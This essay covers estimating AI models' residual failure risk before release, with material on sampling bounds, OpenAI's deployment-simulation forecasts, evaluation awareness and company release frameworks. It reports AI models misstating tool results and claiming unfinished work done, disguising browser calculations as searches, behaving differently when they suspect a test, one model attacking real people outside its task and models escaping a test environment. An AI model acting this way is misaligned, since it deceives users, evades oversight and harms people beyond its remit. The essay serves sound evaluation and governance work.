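Suppose a developer runs 10,000 test conversations, and 12 kinds of failure each appear only once. The chance that the next conversation contains a new kind of failure is about 12 in 10,000, or 0.12%. At 100 million conversations a day, about 120,000 would contain a kind of failure the developer had not seen in testing.

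The estimate can be far off in a small sample. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a general guarantee that, with probability 1 − γ, the error for n independent samples is at most 1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/n). For 10,000 conversations and 95% confidence, that is about 5 percentage points, far larger than 0.12%. Reducing the margin to a tenth of a percentage point would take about 26 million conversations. The guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution, so the actual error will often be much smaller, but a developer can't assume that.

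*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the idea to fuzzing. Its main example was a widely used library for reading JPEG pictures, and the "species" were the different paths that inputs take through the program's code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had found about 5,000 paths and no crashes. Of those paths, 447 had come up exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had come up exactly once, and the estimate had fallen to 8 in 10 million.

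Böhme calls this figure the residual risk, which is narrower than the risk someone accepts by releasing a product. Because an input that crashed the program would count as a new species, the chance of a new crash can't be higher than the chance of finding a new species. Testers can use the estimate to decide whether to stop or continue. Using the time since the last discovery instead was nearly useless, because the rate it implied could change by a factor of 10,000 within seconds.

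If the inputs were independent, the formula for a run with no crashes would give a tighter bound for crashes alone, about 5 in 100 million. They weren't, because this fuzzer builds new inputs from old ones that found something. The Good–Turing estimate also assumes independence, but Böhme found that it still performed well on six programs. It also accounts for how much of the program's behaviour the tests have not reached, which the crash count leaves out.

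Later work found that the estimate can be much too high when testers count small pieces of code instead of whole paths, because one input may reach a thousand new pieces at once. In an example from *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), 100 runs leave 1,021 pieces that were each reached by only one run, which gives an impossible "probability" of 10.2. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such piece, of which there are 3, so their estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, the typical error with this method was a fifth as large as with the older one, and a tester who relied on the older one would have wasted seven times as long before stopping. The same correction applies to a model, since a single conversation can contain several new failures.

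### When the estimate carries over to models

Li and colleagues adapted the Good–Turing problem for a developer deciding whether to release an AI system. Their method lets the developer check the result after every test and stop at any point, without dividing the 5% error among planned stages.

The method works like a series of bets. To rule out a 10% chance of a new kind of failure, a gambler starts with $1. In the simplest version, each test without a new kind multiplies the money by 1.1, and each test with one multiplies it by 0.1. If the true chance were 10% or more, the gambler could not expect to gain, and would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. Once the gambler has $20, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance is now below 10%. If no test shows a new kind of failure, this takes 32 tests, only three more than with a sample size fixed in advance, and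 the developer is free to stop early. One new kind of failure adds about 25 tests. Because almost every failure is new at first, the full method divides the money among bets of different sizes that start at different times.

Researchers used a language model to help sort 5,001 recorded sessions with AI coding agents into 538 kinds of failure. When they drew sessions at random, they needed an average of 3,045 to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%, which is a very loose limit for a release decision.

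The result also depends on how finely the developer divides failures into kinds. With ten broad kinds instead of 538, the tests would probably have found them all quickly, and the estimated chance of a new kind would have fallen almost to zero without any change in the agents. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show this with recordings from motion sensors. Describing only the wearer's activity gave 14 states, and adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement gave 78. With a still finer division, about 95% of use fell into states with fewer than five examples.

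For release decisions, Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new if the developer's existing safeguards would not deal with it. This ties the estimate to what the developer wants to know, but it relies on someone correctly judging whether those safeguards would work.

The tests must also come from the situations where the model will be used, or from a mixture the developer can correct for. The model must stay the same throughout, so retraining it after finding a failure restarts the count, as finding a serious bug did in Microsoft's fuzzing.

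New kinds of failure are harder to grade than known ones, because a grader with a list of things to look for will pass anything that isn't on the list. Li and colleagues allow an automated grader only if every real failure has some chance of going to a more reliable check. In their trial, one version of this method reduced the number of reliable labels from 3,045 to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. Williams and colleagues describe a more direct approach at OpenAI, which audited simulated traffic for new misbehaviour with a preregistered detection threshold of about 3 in 100,000.

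No version of the estimate accounts for severity. A new kind of failure could be as minor as a clumsy apology or as serious as a deleted database. Li and colleagues acknowledge that sampling can't put an upper limit on expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

### Failures that someone is trying to cause

A failure that occurs in one conversation in 10 million stops being rare once somebody learns how to cause it, because an attacker can reuse any input that works. Security reviewers therefore consider the worst outcome an attacker could cause, as Microsoft did with its bug bar.

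An attacker can also keep trying. The table gives the chance of at least one success in a series of independent attempts, calculated the same way as for rare failures.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

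A safeguard that stops 99.9% of attempts will probably fail at least once against someone who makes 1,000. To keep the attacker's overall chance of success below 5% across that many attempts, the success rate for each attempt would have to be under about 1 in 19,500.

Real attempts are not independent. A failure rate of 0.1% could mean that every prompt works once in a thousand tries, or that one prompt in a thousand always works. In the second case, repeating a single prompt barely helps the attacker, but trying 1,000 different prompts still gives a 63% chance of finding one that works, which the attacker can then reuse. A skilled attacker who learns from each refusal may need far fewer attempts than the table shows.

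The developer can reduce the number of attempts as well as the success rate. If it notices the attack and bans the attacker after 20 attempts, a success rate of 0.1% per attempt gives the attacker only about a 2% chance of succeeding, provided the ban holds. The release decision should therefore depend on both how quickly the developer would notice an attack and how often the model refuses.

### Success rates and effort

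The success rate of attacks on a model depends on which attacks are tested. If 1 of 100 attacks works, the rate is 1%. Adding 900 attacks that fail lowers it to 0.1%, although the model is no safer. A measure of effort, such as the hours an expert needs to defeat a safeguard, avoids this problem because an expert will drop attacks that don't work and look for better ones.

Suppose five experts each spend 40 hours trying to break a safeguard and none succeeds. If success were equally likely in every hour, the developer could say with 95% confidence that breaking it takes at least 67 expert hours on average, by the same rule of three that applies to a clean run of tests. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, another team of five with no better information would have a 50% chance of succeeding in the following week. Two hundred hours without a success is therefore modest evidence that the safeguard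 would stop a well-funded group, though it may be enough to show that it would stop a casual attacker.

The result also depends on who the experts are. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) says that the residual risk estimate from fuzzing covers only an attacker whose resources are similar to the tester's or smaller, and whose fuzzer is no more efficient. For a model, the developer would have to report the experts' skill, tools and access, and what counted as success. One expert's quick success would matter more than the average, since real attackers can share what they find. Expert hours measure the effort needed for the first success, but copying it may take almost no effort.

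Some published results combine the two kinds of measure by fixing the number of attempts, as Gray Swan did with its limit of 15 for prompt injection. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to work, the 2.3% success rate against the most resistant model would mean about a 0.16% chance per attempt, or a 79% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. The real figure could be much lower if most of the tasks were impossible for the attackers, or higher if they improved with practice, and a success rate measured over 15 attempts isn't enough to tell which.

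Other results only compare one model with another. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, quoted in November 2026 by the newsletter thezvi, reports "regressions in jailbreak resistance", meaning the models had become easier to talk out of their refusals. OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests both models refuse. Readers can learn from a reported regression that the safeguard got weaker, but not whether an expert would need ten minutes or a month to defeat it. An adjustment like OpenAI's also makes earlier measurements of that effort out of date.

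## Do failure rates measured before release hold afterwards?

A failure rate measured correctly before release can still change afterwards if people use the model differently. Suppose a model fails in 1 in 1,000 coding conversations and 1 in 10,000 others, and a fifth of its conversations are about coding. Its overall failure rate is 28 per 100,000. If coding then grows to half of all conversations because the model is good at it, the rate rises to 55 per 100,000, even though the model hasn't changed.

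Test prompts may also differ from real ones from the first day, and a model may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently. Williams and colleagues tried to reduce these problems by testing each new OpenAI model on real conversations between people and the previous model, a method they call deployment simulation. They then compared the method's forecasts with the failure rates after release.

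### Replaying real conversations

The method has five steps.

1. The developer draws a random sample of recent conversations with the model now in service, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off after a message from the user.
2. The candidate model writes a new reply to that message, in place of the old model's reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
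4. Graders with fixed instructions count each known kind of misbehaviour, including any that the audit has just found. The share of replies that contain it is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders go through the new model's real conversations, and the developer compares the results with the forecasts.

The graders' instructions are the same before and after release, so a gap between the forecast and measured failure rates can't come from a change in how failure is defined. But a grader that misses 40% of failures will miss them both before and after release, so the forecast can match the measured rate while the true rate is higher than either.

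Each replay covers a single reply, so it can't show how a user would have continued the conversation with the new model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and saw no meaningful improvement.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For the earlier launches, Williams and colleagues worked out afterwards what the method would have forecast. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and preregistered three hypotheses, putting them on public record before looking at the outcomes. The first was that the forecasts would be more accurate than assuming every rate would stay where it had been with GPT-5.2. The second was that they would be more accurate than estimates based on the Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's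 set of difficult prompts. The third was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 3 of 100,000 replies.

### Predicting the direction of a change

A developer may simply want to know whether a failure will become more or less common. For disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). The Challenging Prompts don't cover misaligned actions, such as misreporting what a tool returned. With those included, the simulation was right for 84% of changes of at least this size.

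The whole gap between 92% and 54% comes from five cases that only the simulation got right, three about extremism and two about help with violent crime. None of the models produced extremist content on the Challenging Prompts, so those prompts could not show a change in either direction. A developer also doesn't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Over all 27 comparisons, including the small changes, the simulation still did better: it was right 20 times, compared with 16 for the Challenging Prompts, a method OpenAI uses for launch decisions.

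### Predicting the rate itself

The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Claiming to have finished work that is not finished | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning says is untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
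| Encouraging emotional dependence | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while presenting it as a search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The first row shows the method at its best. A developer with this forecast would have known before launch that false reports about tools were about to triple, and the predicted rate was within 5% of the actual one. Across three launches, OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

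Nine of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were wrong by a factor of more than 1.5, and all nine were too low. A forecast that is too low can let a model pass a release gate that it should fail.

The preregistered score measures how much probability a forecast gave to what happened. For a forecast rate p, and K failures among N replies, it is:

score = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

Averaged over the 20 behaviours, the forecasts scored slightly worse than assuming that nothing would change (lower scores are better), although they did better on 11 of the 20. The score gives more weight to common behaviours than to rare ones, and three behaviours largely decided the result. The forecasts gained most on false tool results, but lost slightly more on false statements of fact and a smaller amount on the browser behaviour. Gains and losses on the other 17 nearly cancelled out.

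Many failure rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so assuming no change was hard to improve on. The simulation came closer than that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed by less.

Williams and colleagues first registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They replaced them on 20 April, after making the simulation more realistic, and first looked at the outcomes the next day. Later they found mistakes in the comparison figures, including a GPT-5.2 rate copied as 74 instead of 268. Correcting these mistakes removed the forecasts' small apparent lead over the no-change assumption. Their lead over the Challenging Prompts was still significant, but barely (p = 0.047), and the correction was made after the outcomes were known. The March forecasts, the only ones made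 before release, did not significantly beat either alternative.

### Calculator hacking

The largest forecast error was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model sends a calculation to its web browser tool, then behaves as though it had searched the web. The arithmetic may be correct, but the user is misled about where the answer came from. Williams and colleagues forecast that the rate would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

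If OpenAI had set a threshold of 20 per 100,000 for this behaviour, the forecast would have passed easily, but the released model would have been well over the limit. A confidence bound would not have helped. If the forecast came from about 200,000 replies, it was based on three or four cases, and the 95% upper bound would have been no more than about 5 per 100,000. Such a bound allows for chance in the sample but assumes that the simulation behaves like the real service.

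A developer could allow for errors of this size by dividing the threshold by 21, which would leave a limit of about 0.95 per 100,000. None of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 was that low, so the gate would have blocked all 20, including the ten whose real rates were under 20 per 100,000. OpenAI also acknowledges that when a simulation with occasional large errors predicts a sharp increase, the developer can't be sure that the increase is real.

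To find the source of the error, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. They suspect the main cause was generating the replies through different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

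A developer can run the same check before a launch, using the model already in service. If a behaviour appears in 1 per 100,000 replies in the replay but 11 per 100,000 in real use, the developer has little reason to trust the candidate model's forecast for that behaviour, even if the replay matches real use for other behaviours.

Calculator hacking is also the main evidence that the audit can find failures nobody has listed. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed it before that launch. They call this evidence limited because it concerns one fairly common behaviour. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found nothing new. A behaviour at the preregistered limit of 2.86 per 100,000 would appear 20 times on average in 700,000 conversations, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. Concluding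 that no new behaviour reached that limit also requires assuming that the audit detects anything that occurs at least ten times.

### Can a model tell that it is in a test?

Williams and colleagues gave records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate instance of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. In each group of conventional tests, it labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the runs as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

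A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. Two further measures therefore used the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. One counted explicit statements by the model that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. The other counted "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how someone might be overseeing or judging it.

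| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Alignment evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classed as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | about 100% |
| States that it is in an alignment evaluation | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62% to 76% |

The 26.8% comes mostly from one test about sabotaging a safety evaluation. That test supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 runs in its group, and GPT-5.2 stated its suspicion in 44% of those 6,000. It never did so in eight of the group's other 14 tests.

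The simulated figures come from GPT-5.2 continuing its own conversations. In a real forecast, the candidate continues a conversation in which another model wrote the earlier replies, and a change of style might reveal the simulation. A commenter on the forum version of the study by Williams and colleagues notes that tool errors and other surprises prompt suspicion in both real and simulated use.

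Suspicion of being tested has become much more common in some newer models. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, and the model considered that it might be in an evaluation in 96% of cases, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026). Anthropic had reported about 29% for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, but on its own tests, so the two percentages don't measure the size of the increase. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that this suspicion rose sharply in tests of high autonomy and resistance to shutdown, where a wrong measurement would matter most.

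A hypothetical example shows how much this could distort a failure rate. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the runs in which it suspects a test and in 10% of the others. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluation runs, its measured failure rate is 1.4%. If it suspects one in 5% of runs in real use, its failure rate there is 9.6%.

We can't assume the size or even the direction of the gap between failure rates in tests before release and in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. How a model interprets the purpose of a test may help explain the difference. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing models even where its rates didn't match those in real use.

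Anthropic has said that its models' suspicion that they are being tested makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, argues that the company should also estimate the size of this effect. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during behavioural audits and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. But according to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

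Comparing runs in which the model suspects it is being tested with the rest would not establish whether failure rates hold after release. If 96% of 1,000 runs contain such suspicion, only 40 are left, and even if none of them fails, the upper bound on their failure rate is 7.2%. The scenarios that arouse suspicion may also make a model more likely to misbehave.

A model can mistake real people for part of a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined an incident at the AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside its assigned task. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned without good grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behaviour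 as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

All measures based on the chain of thought depend on the model writing down what influences it. According to 凤凰网, the institute found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with at most 6 minutes for the models the institute had tested before. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. A drop in written suspicion might therefore mean only that the model writes down less of its suspicion. The graders in the deployment simulation have the same weakness, because they rely on the chain of thought to detect some kinds of deception.

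### Agents that use tools

Replaying a conversation is much harder when the model is an agent working with files, programs and websites. One task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and the results depend on the state of those systems at the time. The developer usually can't recreate all of that state. It also can't safely let an unreleased model act on live systems, because the test could cause the leaks and damage it is meant to forecast.

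Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees, and asked a judge based on GPT-5.4 to tell real sessions from simulated ones. At first the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. They then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. With these additions, the judge was wrong 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it were guessing.

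That result applies to one judge, and the simulator was also GPT-5.4. A more capable candidate might notice inconsistencies that GPT-5.4 missed. OpenAI has since acknowledged that errors in simulated tool responses can reveal that the environment is artificial and change the model's behaviour. Having GPT-5.4 replay its own sessions is a better check, and its rates of misbehaviour in those replays were close to the real ones. The method also predicted that GPT-5.5 would be worse than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

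### What outsiders can check

Only OpenAI can repeat the main study, because the conversations are private. To see what an outside evaluator could do, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that people contributed to in 2023 and 2024 in return for free use of ChatGPT. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent conversations. Using WildChat, they correctly identified which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

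Outsiders usually can't read a model's full chain of thought either. Without it, the average error on misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. An evaluator with WildChat and early access to a candidate model could therefore spot a tenfold increase in some common failure, but would have trouble enforcing a threshold if the model's failure rate was close to it.

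WildChat may suit OpenAI's models better than other companies', since all its conversations were with ChatGPT. Its age is a problem for any developer. Even OpenAI's recent conversations can't include requests that people will make only once a model can handle them. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what models can do. They leave failures as rare as 1 in 10 million to other methods, such as weighted sampling. For more common failures, they suggest that developers publish their forecasts at launch and the real rates afterwards, so that readers can judge later forecasts by the accuracy of earlier ones.

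## Who accepts the risk that remains?

A developer that has measured its model's failure rates still has to decide whether they are low enough for release. Microsoft's executives made the equivalent decision for software when a product team and its security advisor could not agree. OpenAI and Anthropic have written rules for deciding whether to release a model, but the rules cover only the most serious risks.

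OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or sabotage by an AI system. Neither policy covers the hypothetical assistant that makes 500 false reports a day, so its developer could release it without anyone formally accepting those failures.

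The table compares the two sets of rules.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company | Internal experts, who draft a Risk Report that other employees then review |
| Who decides | The company's leadership, overseen by a board committee | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
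| Standard of evidence | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | A reasoned case that the benefits justify the risks |
| What the company publishes | Test results and the reasons for the decision, with possible redactions | A Risk Report every three to six months, with possible redactions |

### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI tests each major new model in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability to speed up AI research. The thresholds are based on what a model can do, not how often it fails. A model has "High" capability if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could cause severe harm in an unprecedented way.

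OpenAI may still release a model that reaches the High threshold if the safeguards are good enough. Staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguard against each, how well each safeguard works, and the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, request more tests, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release. OpenAI's leadership may accept or reject the recommendation.

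OpenAI doesn't define "sufficiently minimize" numerically. Staff choose a measure and a minimum score for each safeguard, but the framework doesn't fix those scores or set a rule for combining them. An outsider who knew how often attackers got past every safeguard couldn't work out whether the model should pass.

The board committee is the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Its powers come partly from agreements OpenAI made with the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that criticised the restructuring, explains that the committee can require more safeguards or stop a release. In safety decisions, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

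The committee has used its authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for information had delayed a model on many other occasions. He also said the company had not pushed back. The public doesn't know which models were involved or what worried the committee.

Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can provide strong oversight. The committee's members are part-time, and the group found no public evidence that they have their own staff. As of September 2026, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

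The April 2025 version of the framework appears to be still in force, although OpenAI has said it is out of date. In July 2026, the company disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 18 August it announced that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, it used the existing framework to classify its new model Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first model to receive that rating. OpenAI does not seem to have published a replacement framework since. In November it released another model rated Critical, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

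The 2025 framework had no standard for Critical models. OpenAI committed to halting development of any such model until it had specified one, and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI improvised its safeguards for Astra when it needed them. OpenAI could answer that it slowed training and did specify stronger safeguards before release. But a company that sets a standard when a finished model is awaiting release has a reason to choose one the model can meet.

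The Hugging Face incident also showed that no rule about residual risk can help people weigh a risk they haven't recognised. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. The harm came during testing, before any release decision.

### How a safety case differs from a checklist

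OpenAI has since begun to use safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators and engineers have long used them in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for good results. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of older industries, because each new level of capability brings unfamiliar behaviour.

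By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced and described a safety review at each stage from training to public release. The framework to codify them had still been unfinished in late September.

A checklist records whether people completed certain tasks. For the assistant that misreports its work, the tasks might be to measure the rate of false reports and install a program to catch them. The developer could truthfully check off both and still not know how many false reports will reach users. In a safety case, the developer has to connect the two items to a conclusion, as in this invented example.

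| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | A false report that tests were run reaches the user in at most 1 of 100,000 tasks. |
| Argument | The assistant makes such a report in at most 1 of 1,000 tasks. A separate program compares each report with the test log and stops at least 99% of the false ones. |
| Evidence | The assistant made 6 false reports in 12,000 independent test tasks. The program stopped all 299 false reports that engineers planted. |

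Six failures in 12,000 tests give an upper confidence bound just under 1 in 1,000. A run of 299 with no misses puts the miss rate below 1%. Multiplying the two bounds gives 1 in 100,000. Each bound has a 5% risk of error, so the developer can be at least 90% confident in the claim if the rest of the argument is sound.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that real false reports are as easy to catch as planted ones. The assistant might make most of its false reports when the test system crashes and leaves no log to compare them with. If the program stopped only 80% of real false reports, one could reach the user in 1 of 5,000 tasks, 20 times as often as claimed. A reviewer can find this problem by reading the argument, then ask for tests with a missing log.

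In Microsoft's security review, the questionnaire was a checklist and the threat models were closer to safety cases. Even a long, well-written safety case can leave out the failure that matters most, because its author usually wants the system approved and chooses which claims to make. A checklist mostly avoids this danger.

### From capability levels to Risk Reports at Anthropic

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, consisted mainly of if-then commitments. If a model reached a stated level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to adopt stricter safeguards. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL) and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. In May 2025, it put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect, including classifiers that block dangerous material about chemical and biological weapons.

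When Anthropic (2026) introduced version 3.0 of this policy in February, it said the policy had pushed it to build better safeguards and encouraged other developers to write similar policies. But it had found capability thresholds much more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing them wasn't enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials with people took so long that stronger models were available by the time the trials finished.

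Anthropic also blamed slow government action and a political climate hostile to regulation. It feared that no company could alone meet the requirements at the higher levels. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

Under the earlier policy, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of the policy separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt in any case from stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic won't commit to the stricter ones on its own, because if a careful developer stopped building models, the least careful developers would set the pace of development.

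A Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal models that pose significant extra risk. The company must describe the threats it considered, its evidence, its safeguards and the risk that remains, then explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic doesn't publish a new report with each launch, but if a new model is significantly more capable than those in the last report, it publishes a separate discussion of how that model changes the analysis.

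Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve the report. They then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors. The board and the Trust have to give their own approval only when a decision to go ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk analysis", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little risk because other developers' models already pose so much.

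Anthropic must get outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. A model is highly capable if, for example, it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Redactions are significant if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge the company's conclusions. Anthropic decides for itself whether a model is highly capable, but the board or the Trust can find that a report is significantly redacted even if the executives disagree.

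The reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Their comments can therefore arrive after the executives have decided. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may later require this.

Version 3.2, in April 2026, gave the Trust new powers to request an outside review and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026). This partly answers the objection that executives control when outside reviews happen. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons and the rules for updates between reports.

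### The problem with comparing risks

Marginal risk analysis is the most debatable part of these rules. It is sometimes correct, because if a freely available model already gives full instructions for an attack, a second model that gives the same instructions adds little danger. But every developer can make this argument about the others' models. The first company to release a dangerous model can then lower the standard for all of them, and each later release seems to add little risk even though the total may be high.

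Both companies try to limit the argument. OpenAI may relax its safeguards only after it has rigorously confirmed that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. It must also announce the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic relies mainly on extra approval by the board and the Trust, and on a promise to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms.

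Anthropic also promises to delay development and release in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model but can't yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all its relevant competitors can make such a case and its own precautions are weaker. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either applies. Neither promise takes effect if several close competitors all have weak safeguards, which is when stopping would hurt the company most.

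Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, as published in February 2025, covers the company's most capable models. Anyone who recommends releasing one must argue that safeguards have reduced its risk to low or medium and that its benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Executives or their delegates make the final decision. This resembles the old escalation procedure, except that executives decide on every model with a high-risk capability, not only on disputed ones.

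### What the EU and California require

The EU and California have turned parts of these company policies into legal duties. Developers can use the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs the code agrees to identify and analyse a model's "systemic" risks and compare them with its own acceptance criteria, which must include a safety margin. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must restrict or withhold the model, or add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

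OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which shares its name with Microsoft's document, describes how OpenAI carries out these steps. OpenAI sorts capabilities into tiers. In the highest tier for cyberattacks, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI has treated a model as having reached a new tier when it couldn't rule that out. This applies the stricter burden of proof, "hold unless shown safe", to capability, but the model then needs more safeguards and its release isn't necessarily blocked.

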